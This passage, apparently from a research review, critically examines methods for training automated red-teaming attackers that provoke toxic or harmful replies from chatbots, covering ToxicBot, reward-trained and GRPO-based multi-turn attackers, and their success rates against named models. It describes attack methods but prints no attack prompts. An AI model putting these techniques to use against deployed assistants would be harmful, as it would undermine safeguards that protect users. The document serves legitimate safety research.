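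NT's own toxicity score complicates this, but it looks wrong. The score is 0.356, almost identical to SA's. If it were right, two equally toxic attackers would have had success rates of 12% and 42%, which would be good evidence for escalation because a toxic style alone would not explain the difference. But an attacker trained only on non-toxic comments shouldn't be that toxic, and in Chen and colleagues' tests on other chatbots, the messages in the NT conversations averaged between 0.061 and 0.076. Those tests used different openers, but the opener is only one message in five, so it can directly change the average by at most 0.2, and the averages differ by at least 0.28. A more toxic opener could also have made the later messages more toxic, but a mistake in the table seems at least as likely.

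Chen and colleagues also report that the toxicity of ToxicBot's messages rises by an average of 0.3 per turn. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so four such rises would exceed it, and the figure can't describe a steady climb over a full conversation. They calculated it from conversations in which the attack had worked. It would be better to measure the average toxicity of ToxicBot's messages at each turn across all conversations, including those in which the attack failed.

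The most useful missing experiment would shuffle the ten comments within each of the 1,000 SA dialogues and retrain the attacker. This would keep the mix of comments but remove the escalation. If TSG stayed near 42%, that would suggest the result came from the toxic comments themselves rather than their order.

### The 205 openers

ToxicBot doesn't write the first message, so its results also depend on the list of openers. Chen and colleagues built their list by using random Reddit comments to start 500 conversations between ToxicBot and DialoGPT-medium. They kept the 205 distinct comments whose conversations included a toxic reply at any point.

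To test the list, they trained ToxicBot on unsorted dialogues made from another Jigsaw dataset, of Wikipedia comments, and compared three sources of openers.

| Openers | TSG | NT2T | Attacker's own toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 2% | 1% | 0.064 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 10% | 5% | 0.120 |
| The 205 selected comments | 36% | 14% | 0.238 |

With the selected openers, an attacker trained on unsorted dialogues reached a success rate of 36%, compared with 42% for the SA attacker, and the difference could be chance. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablation. According to Chen and colleagues, that test also used the 205 openers, yet the attacker trained on random dialogues reached only 10%. The source of the training comments is the only difference they describe that might explain the discrepancy. The opener test included three unsorted arrangements, one of them with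 only non-toxic comments, and the selected openers raised TSG by at least 25 percentage points in all three. Sorting may therefore matter much less than the earlier ablation suggests.

The benefit of *selecting* the openers is also unclear. The 500 conversations used to find them began with unselected Reddit comments, and 205 of them (41%) succeeded. Chen and colleagues don't specify which version of ToxicBot they used. If it was the SA version, choosing the best openers raised its success rate on DialoGPT-medium from 41% to 42%. If it was an unsorted version, ordinary Reddit comments and unsorted training were enough to match the SA result. The table can't separate these possibilities because it compares selected Reddit comments with unselected text from elsewhere. A random sample of Reddit comments would have been the natural control.

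The openers were also chosen and tested on the same chatbot, DialoGPT-medium. That favours the selected list, since a comment could have been chosen for triggering a weakness that only DialoGPT-medium has. Chen and colleagues' tests on other chatbots are a better guide to whether the openers work more widely.

The study's best-known number also comes from these openers. Only 37 of the 205 had worked as single messages, so Chen and colleagues concluded that single-message tests miss the other 82%. This comparison favors conversations, since each opener was selected because its conversation had succeeded once, and both chatbots choose their words partly at random. When Chen and colleagues used the openers in new conversations, about 40% of those conversations produced a toxic reply. It is fairer to compare that 40% with the 18% success rate of the openers alone.

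The target has five chances to fail in each conversation, which could explain much of that gap. If every opener had the same 18% chance of working alone, sending each one five separate times would make the target fail at least once for about 63% of them, more than the conversations did. The real figure would be lower, because some openers probably work nearly every time and others almost never. Chen and colleagues would need to send each opener five separate times to show how much the conversation itself adds.

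### Conversations in which the replies are real

More recent attackers learn from dialogues in which each message follows from the one before. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write about 400 such dialogues, starting from a few handwritten examples of each of four general tactics. The model also wrote a short note before each message on how the conversation was going and what to try next. They then fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the messages and notes. When they trained the attacker again without the notes, the replies it drew were noticeably less harmful.

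Guo and colleagues also found that they didn't need all 400 dialogues. They tried training on all 400 and on the 200, 100 or 50 least similar, each followed by a further round of training, and 100 gave the best balance of variety and harmful replies. They acknowledge that the attacker still depends on the handwritten templates, so the range and quality of those templates limit what it can learn.

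*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* uses this method with 397 conversations, in which Zephyr-7B-beta plays both the attacker and the target. An attacker fine-tuned only on these had an average attack success rate of 44.3% against six open models and 29.6% against six closed ones. Success rates ranged from 60.5% on Llama-3.3-70B to 1.5% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Using Zephyr as the target may partly explain this range. It was the easiest of the six targets that Guo and colleagues' final attacker faced, so the training conversations may contain few examples of a target that resists. The researchers use these dialogues as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which raised both averages above 80%.

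Unlike the approach described so far, *RedCoder* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the training conversations to have succeeded. Its attacker tries to get coding assistants to write programs with security flaws. To build the training data, Mo, Liu and colleagues had one model attack another repeatedly, checked the resulting code with an automated tool, and kept only the conversations that produced a flaw. A safety filter replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal, after which the attacker could continue. The training data can therefore include examples of what to do after a refusal, which ToxicBot's training data lacked.

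Mo and colleagues also train only on the attacker's side. In the notation used earlier, where $x_i$ is the attacker's message and $y_i$ is the target's reply, they raise

$$\sum_i \log p_r(x_i \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})$$

This looks much like ToxicBot's objective, but here $y_{i-1}$ actually replies to $x_{i-1}$, and $x_i$ responds to it, so the attacker can learn something useful from the history. The finished attacker got flawed code from CodeGemma-7B in 61.2% of its conversations, compared with 23.5% when the researchers sent the tasks directly. It also looks up tactics from a stored collection during the conversation, so the improvement doesn't come from the training conversations alone.

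Generated conversations can also teach a model to keep playing a malicious user, a role that safety-trained models often refuse or drop partway through. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) fine-tunes a simulated user on dialogues that pursue a stated malicious goal. The simulated user then stays fixed while the researchers train a separate model to monitor its conversations.

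Another option is to train on real conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model called UserLM on 343,951 ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. UserLM predicts the user's next message from the conversation so far and a one-line summary of what the user wants, whereas chatbots are normally trained to predict the assistant's reply. It also learns when to end a conversation, because the researchers put an end marker after the assistant's last reply in each one.

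UserLM simulates ordinary users, not attackers, but it shows what recorded data can add. In its opening messages, 94.6% of the words were unique by Naous and colleagues' measure of variety, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user. Training also worked better starting from a raw language model than from one already trained as an assistant. People also wrote ToxicBot's comments, but to other people on a website, whereas UserLM's data shows how people respond to a chatbot.

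Recorded conversations go out of date. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains a similar simulator on WildChat and notes that the dataset covers only conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers trained a second simulator on later conversations with other assistants and reserved it for testing. An attacker built from old logs would have the same problem, because people change how they write as chatbots change.

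*SEMA* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Its attacker learns without any outside collection of attacks and plans all its messages in advance, without reading the target's replies. Its success suggests that an attack over several turns can work without responding to the target. ToxicBot might work this way too, since its training data gave it no practice in responding. This could be tested by saving the messages from its conversations and sending them again in new ones, whatever the target replies. If the success rate stayed the same, ToxicBot would be gaining nothing from reading the replies.

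## How the dialogue-trained attacker did against other chatbots

Chen and colleagues also ran ToxicBot against three chatbots that they had not used to build it. At its best, it drew a toxic reply from BlenderBot-large in 34% of conversations, from BlenderBot-small in 67% and from DialoGPT-large in 65%, so the attack carries over to other targets. But in most of the successful conversations, the target was toxic only after ToxicBot had been. Non-toxic messages from ToxicBot drew toxic replies in at most 10% to 12% of conversations, and messages written by people drew them about as often.

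### Results on three chatbots

Each conversation again had five turns, and each setting had 100 conversations. For comparison, Chen and colleagues replaced ToxicBot's messages with text from the three human-written collections that Si and colleagues had used: polite chat, openly offensive messages and messages from BAD. They sampled the polite chat twice, once for single-turn tests and once for multi-turn tests.

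The NT attacker was trained only on non-toxic comments, and the SA attacker was trained on comments sorted from mild to toxic. Both began with openers from RealToxicityPrompts, except in the third ToxicBot row, where the SA attacker used the 205 selected openers. The table gives a range where the average toxicity of the messages differed between chatbots.

| Messages | Average toxicity of messages | BlenderBot-large TSG | NT2T | BlenderBot-small TSG | NT2T | DialoGPT-large TSG | NT2T |
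|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBot, NT | 0.061–0.076 | 1% | 0% | 9% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| ToxicBot, SA | 0.345–0.400 | 33% | 8% | 60% | 9% | 41% | 12% |
| ToxicBot, SA with selected openers | 0.459–0.492 | 34% | 10% | 67% | 11% | 65% | 12% |
| BAD messages | 0.217 | 10% | 7% | 15% | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| Offensive messages | 0.563 | 24% | 4% | 76% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Polite chat, single-turn | 0.074 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
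| Polite chat, multi-turn | 0.049–0.051 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ToxicBot drew far more toxic replies than polite chat did from every chatbot. The two BlenderBots make this a fair test of transfer, because they have a different design from DialoGPT and their developers fine-tuned them on different conversations. This result and the pilot's evidence that earlier turns can change a BlenderBot's reply are the most solid findings in the study.

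It's less clear that ToxicBot's attacks are subtle. With the selected openers, its messages' toxicity scores averaged just under the 0.5 threshold, so many of them must have been toxic or close to it. In 24 of the 34 successes on BlenderBot-large, the target was toxic only in reply to toxic messages. The same was true of 56 of 67 successes on BlenderBot-small and 53 of 65 on DialoGPT-large. The NT attacker, whose messages were about as mild as polite chat, had very little success.

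### Which differences could be chance

A rate measured on 100 conversations is rough. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of conversations, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This gives a range of 5.5% to 17.4% for 10 successes in 100, 57.3% to 75.4% for ToxicBot's 67% on BlenderBot-small, and 66.8% to 83.3% for the offensive messages' 76%.

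Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so the next table gives an interval for the difference itself, calculated by combining the two Wilson intervals (Newcombe's method). Each cell shows the lead of ToxicBot with the selected openers, in percentage points, followed by the 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| ToxicBot's lead over | BlenderBot-large | BlenderBot-small | DialoGPT-large |
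|---|---|---|---|
| BAD messages, TSG | +24 (13 to 35) | +52 (39 to 62) | +48 (35 to 59) |
| Offensive messages, TSG | +10 (−3 to 22) | −9 (−21 to 4) | baseline figure unreliable |
| BAD messages, NT2T | +3 (−5 to 11) | +7 (−1 to 15) | 0 (−9 to 9) |
| Better of the two polite samples, NT2T | +8 (1 to 16) | +11 (5 to 19) | +10 (3 to 18) |
| SA attacker without the selected openers, TSG | +1 (−12 to 14) | +7 (−6 to 20) | +24 (10 to 37) |

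ToxicBot clearly drew more toxic replies overall than the BAD messages did. On NT2T, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues set out to find, it has no clear lead over them on any of the three chatbots. Even with the three pooled, the difference between ToxicBot's 33 successes in 300 and the BAD messages' 23 in 300 could be chance. ToxicBot beats polite chat on NT2T, though only narrowly on BlenderBot-large.

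The selected openers made a clear difference only on DialoGPT-large. Chen and colleagues had selected them on DialoGPT-medium, a smaller version of the same model, so the openers may exploit something particular to DialoGPT. On the BlenderBots, any benefit was too small for this test to detect.

These intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. They assume the conversations are independent, although several could start from similar openers, and they are based on only one trained copy of each attacker.

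### The offensive messages and an impossible figure

ToxicBot did not outperform every baseline on BlenderBot-small, although Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that it "outperforms all these methods". The offensive messages reached a TSG of 76%, compared with ToxicBot's 67%. That difference could be chance, but the SA attacker without the selected openers reached only 60%, and its 16-point deficit (3 to 28) against the offensive messages is harder to attribute to chance.

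Chen and colleagues point out that the offensive messages were more toxic than ToxicBot's, which matters if the aim is to get past a filter on users' messages. A developer who only wants to know whether BlenderBot-small returns insults could use the existing list instead of training an attacker.

The figures for the same messages on DialoGPT-large, an NT2T of 6% and a TSG of 3%, can't both be right. Every conversation that counts towards NT2T contains a toxic reply, so it also counts towards TSG, and NT2T can't be higher than TSG.

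The 3% is probably the wrong figure. DialoGPT-large's replies to the offensive messages had an average toxicity of 0.121, higher than the 0.086 for its replies to the BAD messages, which had a TSG of 17%. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* also found that offensive messages from this collection worked about equally well on BlenderBot-large and DialoGPT, and here their TSG on BlenderBot-large was 24%. ToxicBot's 65% would still be clearly higher unless the true figure were above about 50%.

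Several numbers in the paper's prose also differ from its tables:

- The prose gives the NT attacker's TSG as 0%, 1% and 2% on BlenderBot-large, BlenderBot-small and DialoGPT-large. Those are its NT2T rates, and the TSG rates are 1%, 9% and 5%.
- One summary swaps the best NT2T rates of the two BlenderBots, giving the large one 11% and the small one 10%.
- The introduction reports the safety filter's results as NT2T rates, but the defence table labels the same numbers as TSG, averaged over the four versions of ToxicBot.

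None of these slips changes the overall picture, but anyone citing the study should take the figures from the tables.

The two defence tables are inconsistent for the attacker trained on randomly arranged comments. The distillation table gives it a TSG of 9% on BlenderBot-small and 1% on BlenderBot-large, which are exactly the NT attacker's figures, so the row may have the wrong label. The filter table lists how far each rate fell, and adding the falls back gives 12% on BlenderBot-small, 4% on BlenderBot-large and 10% on DialoGPT-large.

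If those reconstructed rates are right, switching from random to sorted dialogues raised TSG on three more chatbots, from 12% to 60%, from 4% to 33% and from 10% to 41%, a large gap like the one on DialoGPT-medium. The SA dialogues' larger share of toxic comments could explain the gap just as well as their order.

### Weak and missing baselines

The BAD messages are again a poor stand-in for people trying to provoke a chatbot, because they come without their original conversations. The sample was also mild, with an average toxicity of 0.217, about half the 0.423 that Si and colleagues reported for their own BAD sample.

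People did far better in the original conversations. By Xu and colleagues' counts, 4,581 of the 5,784 BAD dialogues (79%) contained at least one offensive reply from the bot, even though some of the bots had safety filters. For BlenderBot-large without a filter, 29.4% of individual replies were offensive, whereas in Chen and colleagues' test, BAD messages drew even one toxic reply from it in only 10% of conversations. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because people judged the replies in BAD while Chen and colleagues used the Perspective API, and BAD's conversations had seven bot replies instead of five. Still, ToxicBot's lead over the BAD messages isn't evidence that it would draw more toxic replies than a person would in a live conversation.

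Chen and colleagues describe ToxicBuddy's messages as less effective in conversation, but their results don't include it. Both studies tested BlenderBot-large, which allows a rough comparison. ToxicBot's 10% NT2T rate on that model means 10 successful conversations, which contain 50 of the 500 message-reply pairs. By Si and colleagues' count, its rate would be between 2%, if each of those conversations had only one successful pair, and 10%, if all 50 pairs were successes. ToxicBuddy's rate was 6.67%, or 10.57% with clustering, so it was probably better per message at getting toxic replies to non-toxic messages.

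The obvious control would be to have DialoGPT-medium play the attacker from the same openers, with no extra training. Without that control, it is unclear how much of ToxicBot's success comes from the stitched dialogues and how much from letting two Reddit-trained chatbots talk to each other. A smaller test against DialoGPT-medium gives some reason to doubt that the stitched dialogues explain all of it. An attacker trained on randomly arranged comments reached a TSG of 7%, while non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, sent in random order, reached 4%. Both had an NT2T of 4%.

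### Distillation and a safety filter

Chen and colleagues tried two of the defences that Si and colleagues had tested against ToxicBuddy. One was knowledge distillation, which they tested by comparing BlenderBot-large with two smaller, distilled BlenderBots. The SA attacker's TSG was 33% on the large model, 5% on the medium one and 60% on the small one. The averages across all four versions of ToxicBot were about 15%, 3.6% and 34.5%, respectively.

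If distillation itself made chatbots safer, both distilled models should have improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that BlenderBot-small is unusually sensitive to its input. It was also the most repetitive of the three chatbots in the main test. With the selected openers, the Self-BLEU score for three-word sequences was 0.777 on BlenderBot-small, compared with 0.598 on BlenderBot-large and 0.369 on DialoGPT-large. Many of BlenderBot-small's 67 toxic conversations may therefore contain much the same toxic reply and reveal only a few distinct faults.

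The safety filter worked much better. It cut the SA attacker's TSG from 33% to 2% on BlenderBot-large, from 60% to 10% on BlenderBot-small and from 41% to 9% on DialoGPT-large. All three drops are far too large to be due to chance. The filter still leaves a real problem on BlenderBot-small, where the Wilson interval for the remaining 10% is 5.5% to 17.4%.

Chen and colleagues describe removing the flagged replies and then recalculating the rate. In a working chatbot, a filter would also change the rest of the conversation. Xu and colleagues' two-stage system replaces an unsafe reply with a change of subject, which the chatbot then reads as part of the history on its next turn. This might stop a conversation from getting worse, or give an attacker more chances to find something the filter misses. Testing the effect would require new conversations with the filter switched on.

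Chen and colleagues warn that the filter could make the chatbot less useful, but they don't measure this. Xu and colleagues measured it for several filters on BlenderBot-large. In friendly conversations, the filter trained partly on BAD changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, compared with 4.9% for an older filter. Raters showed no clear preference between the chatbot with the BAD-trained filter and without it. A good filter can therefore leave a chatbot almost as useful to ordinary users, at least if its replies to them are already mostly inoffensive.

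### Old targets and newer assistants

ToxicBot's targets, DialoGPT (2019) and BlenderBot (2020), were already dated when Chen and colleagues posted their paper in July 2023. Neither had the safety training that current assistants receive. Xu and colleagues note that BlenderBot's developers used no safety technique in training, and that DialoGPT's developers removed offensive Reddit communities from the training data. Chen and colleagues mention ChatGPT in their abstract but did not include it in their experiments.

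No one appears to have published a test of a ToxicBot-style attacker, trained on stitched dialogues and scored on toxicity, against the safety-trained assistants of 2025 and 2026.

Some newer studies test parts of the idea. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 often mirror the tone of toxic prompts, while non-toxic prompts mostly get non-toxic replies. This resembles ToxicBot's results, where most successes followed toxic messages. But those two models predate 2025, and the study measures what models do when prompted to be toxic, which is easier than provoking them in conversation. *ToxSearch* (2025) uses automated search, instead of a trained attacker, to evolve prompts meant to draw toxic replies. It finds that toxicity roughly halves when the same prompts are used on most other models.

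Trained attackers that hold a conversation still work on more recent assistants when the goal is harmful content. In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned small models as attackers and report success rates of 90% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 70% against GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 the most resistant. They give GPT-4o as an example of the model whose replies helped select the training data, so the Gemini result is better evidence that the attack transfers to other models. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) trains an attacker that reads the target's replies and decides when to stop. This attacker had the highest first-attempt success rate of the methods compared and used almost the fewest turns. The attackers in both papers pursue a specific harmful goal, so their success rates can't predict how often an assistant would turn abusive in an open-ended chat.

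## Training an attacker by reward

ToxicBuddy and ToxicBot both finished training before they sent their first message, so neither could learn from the replies. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn from them, and in the best-known early test this training raised the share of offensive replies from 3.7% to 42.3%. That test used single questions, but in a conversation it is much harder to tell which of several messages led to an offensive reply.

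### Four attackers built from one model

In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared reward training with three simpler methods. All four attackers came from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The target was the same model, prompted to act as a chatbot. Each attacker wrote one question at a time, and a classifier trained on BAD scored the reply.

The *zero-shot* attacker's prompt contained no examples, only the start of a list of questions to ask someone, which Gopher continued. The prompt included no instruction to be provocative, yet 18,444 of the half-million questions Gopher generated drew an offensive reply.

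The *few-shot* attacker used the same prompt with five of those earlier questions added. The software picked them at random with weights proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

The *supervised* attacker, as described earlier, was fine-tuned on the questions that had worked, and the *reinforcement-learning* attacker started from it. The reward was

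$$R(x, y) = -\log\,(1 - r(x, y))$$

The reward is 0.69 when the classifier's probability is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker gains most from replies to which the classifier assigns a probability close to 1. An output with no question mark received a reward of −3.

An attacker trained only on this reward could end up repeating one profitable question. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

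$$\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_w p_r(w) \log \frac{p_r(w)}{p_0(w)}$$

Here $p_0(w)$ is the supervised model's probability for the next word $w$, and $p_r(w)$ is the current attacker's. Suppose there are only two possible words and the supervised model gives one of them a 10% chance. An attacker that raises this to 20% pays a penalty of 0.04, while one that raises it to 90% pays 1.76. The training minimises

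$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ falls as the attacker earns more. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves the attacker freer to change. The table gives the results for three values, with opening questions that people wrote for BAD as a comparison.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% |
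| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% |

The trained attacker did only slightly better than people with the strongest penalty. It did more than three times as well with the weakest, but most of its questions had become variations on one idea.

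Much of the gain came from inoffensive questions, which ToxicBot was also meant to produce but rarely did. At α = 0.3, only 18.9% of the questions were offensive. Even if all of those had drawn offensive replies, inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies would still make up at least 23.4% of all pairs, compared with 3.1% for the human questions. This comparison is fairer than the earlier ones with BAD, because an opening question loses no context when it is sent alone.

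Perez and colleagues also report exact figures for one reward-trained attacker. They label it α = 0.3, but the figures add up only for α = 0.4. On that reading, 10.1% of the attacker's inoffensive questions drew an offensive reply, compared with 4.8% of the inoffensive human questions and 3.2% of the inoffensive zero-shot ones. This means that even the most tightly restrained attacker had learned to do more than ask offensive questions.

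Two features of the experiment make the trained attacker look more effective than it otherwise would. The same classifier supplied the reward and counted the successes, so the attacker would score higher if it learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The attacker and target were also built from the same underlying model, which the researchers expect to help the attacker because it is likely to bring up subjects on which the target has problems.

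### 4,000 conversations with a prompted attacker

For conversations, Perez and colleagues prompted Gopher to play a user who subtly provokes the chatbot without being too toxic, instead of using their reward-trained attacker. They generated 4,000 dialogues with each of four set-ups. In the first, the attacker wrote its own opening message. In the second, it continued from one of the zero-shot questions. In the third, the few-shot version, its prompt included two example conversations drawn from 85 BAD dialogues with at least seven offensive bot replies, which is every bot reply in a 14-message conversation. In the fourth, used for comparison, Gopher played both sides with the ordinary chatbot prompt.

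With all three provocative set-ups, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The longer a run of offensive replies had lasted, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should end such conversations as early as possible.

These results don't prove that one offensive reply causes the next. Some conversations begin on a worse subject or with a more aggressive attacker, and those conversations will make up most of any sample selected for long runs of offensive replies. To test for causation, the researchers could have replaced an offensive reply with a harmless one and continued the conversation from there.

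### A conversation as a series of decisions

To train an attacker on whole conversations, researchers usually describe the conversation as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, set out the problem this way. In the notation used earlier, with $g$ for the attacker's goal, the *state* before message $i$ is everything the attacker knows:

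$$s_i = (g, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})$$

The *action* is the next message, $x_i$. The target's reply $y_i$ then completes the next state, $s_{i+1}$. If $R_i$ is the reward after reply $i$ and the conversation has $n$ turns, the attacker's objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_i\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Often every $R_i$ is zero until the attack succeeds.

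Delayed reward makes learning difficult. Suppose the target produces harmful content in its fifth reply. The attacker's first message may have introduced a subject that made the fifth message work, or it may have achieved nothing, but the reward is the same in either case. If the training program credits only the fifth message, the attacker won't learn to use early messages to set up later ones. If it credits all five equally, it reinforces useless messages along with useful ones. Equal credit can still work, because useful openings lead to success more often than useless ones, but the attacker may need a great many conversations to learn the difference.

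### Predicting the future or comparing branches

Belaire and colleagues address the delay with a prediction. Their attacker has two levels. A high-level model reads the conversation and writes a *guide*, a short instruction about the approach to take next, and a low-level model turns the guide into a message. A separate network, called a critic, learns to estimate how much each guide will eventually be worth. With $u_i$ for the guide, the estimate is

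$$Q(s_i, u_i) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(y_i) - h(x_i) + \gamma V(s_{i+1})\,]$$

where $h$ is the probability that a safety classifier gives to "unsafe", and $V(s_{i+1})$ is the value the critic expects from the rest of the conversation. This last term carries credit back to early messages. A message that gets a harmless reply can still score well if it leads somewhere promising. Subtracting $h(x_i)$ penalises the attacker for harmful messages of its own, so the preference for innocuous wording is part of the objective.

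Training the low-level model requires an estimate of how much each word contributed to the reward. To get this, the researchers blank out one or two words at a time and measure how far the reward falls. They keep the target's original reply, so the calculation measures how the words affect the classifier's score for the exchange, not whether the target would have answered differently without them.

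On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the full attacker succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B within five turns in 75.2% of cases. The rate was 47.0% when the researchers left the high-level model untrained, and 31.2% when they removed it. Training the high-level model clearly helped, but some of the gain might come from guides that work better immediately. Retraining it with $\gamma$ set to zero would show how much the look-ahead contributes.

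*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* trains the attacker without a critic. The reward is 1 if any reply in the conversation scores above 0.5 on a safety classifier and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty for drifting from the supervised model. To work out which messages helped, the method branches the conversation at each turn. The attacker writes four alternative messages, the target answers each one, and the method continues from a limited number of the resulting branches.

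The program then compares the finished conversations using *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that most of the recent attackers share. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, give the central formula. If attempt $j$ at a goal earns the reward $R_j$, its *advantage* is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of all attempts in the group and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. (In practice, the program adds a tiny number to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

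A small example has two possible first messages, A and B, each continued in four different ways. Three of A's conversations succeed and one of B's does. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

| First message | Rewards | Advantages | Average for the first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +0.5 |
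| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 |

Four conversations begin with message A, so A receives the average of their advantages. This average is higher than B's, which suggests that A is the better opening. If the eight conversations were unrelated, each opening would occur only once and get the full +1 or −1, even if the result depended on luck later in the conversation. The estimates are rougher towards the end of the tree, where fewer conversations share each message.

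Branching raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points across three targets, compared with separate conversations. Some of that gain may come from trying a wider range of messages rather than from better credit assignment.

In the tree-based study, reinforcement learning also penalised the attacker for things it had done correctly. The attacker has to label its private planning and its message with fixed markers, which it had learned to do during supervised fine-tuning. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of its conversations had a negative advantage, and the training program penalised everything in them, including the correctly placed markers. The attacker began to use the format less reliably, and the share of invalid outputs rose from almost zero to over 70%. The researchers fixed this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever the advantage was negative.

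Attack success rose as the researchers extended training conversations from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward, given only at the end, becomes too weak a signal in longer conversations, but they didn't test this directly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the delay by rewarding each message for the reply it gets. A message that meets a refusal gets almost no reward, even if it makes a later one succeed. In theory this should discourage the attacker from using early messages to prepare for later ones, but their best attacker still got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 for 91.0% of HarmBench's requests in conversations of up to five turns. A second reward may have helped, because it was based on a language model's judgment of the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they built on one another. The researchers don't compare this arrangement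 with a single reward at the end, so it isn't clear which works better.

### NVIDIA's attacker for unfamiliar goals

Most of these attackers are trained on the kind of harm their scorer can recognise. In April 2026, NVIDIA researchers tested whether an attacker could learn to write attacks for goals absent from its training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, they trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, to produce single-message attacks for any goal described in words.

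The goals came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The training goals were mostly offensive content such as insults, threats and slurs. The held-out goals mostly concerned computer code, including malware, programs that rely on nonexistent software packages, and control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal.

For each goal, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The researchers combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 training prompts. The attacker wrote five attacks for each prompt, the target answered, and a judge model applied the rubric. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 if the program couldn't extract an attack from its output.

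With these rewards, GRPO can discourage or reinforce a failed attack, depending on the other outputs in its group. If one attack succeeds, three fail and one output is malformed, the advantages are about +1.97 for the success, −0.37 for each failure and −0.84 for the malformed output. If four attacks fail and one output is malformed, the failures get +0.5 each and the malformed output gets −2. Training then makes the failed attacks more likely, only because they were readable. The attacker learns how to attack only from groups with at least one success, which are rare for hard goals. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all five will fail about 90% of the time.

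The researchers tested the attacker on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b-it. For familiar goals, Qwen3-235B-A22B judged the replies with the generated rubrics. For held-out goals, they used garak's own detectors, which rely mainly on fixed text patterns and were not used in training.

On familiar goals, the attacker with the best validation results succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On held-out goals, the rates were 29.35% and 20.87%. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, succeeded 37.8% of the time on held-out goals. The untrained model is a strong baseline because it received the same detailed prompts, with the same examples and disguises.

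The training does carry over to new goals, but the gain shrinks from 51 percentage points to between 8 and 17. The gain on familiar goals may be larger because the test prompts came from the same generated pool as the training prompts, because the scorer used the same kind of rubric as the reward, or both. The held-out test changed the goals and the scorer together. Since the familiar goals also came from garak, the researchers could separate these effects by running garak's detectors on both sets of replies.

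Both trained and untrained attackers scored 0% on some held-out goals. The larger model had changed important details of the goal while writing the prompts, so the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the detector checked for. For example, one detector checked for an image link in a particular format that the prompts did not clearly request. More training wouldn't have fixed this, because the mistake was in the instructions. The detectors also missed some real successes and counted some partial refusals as successes.

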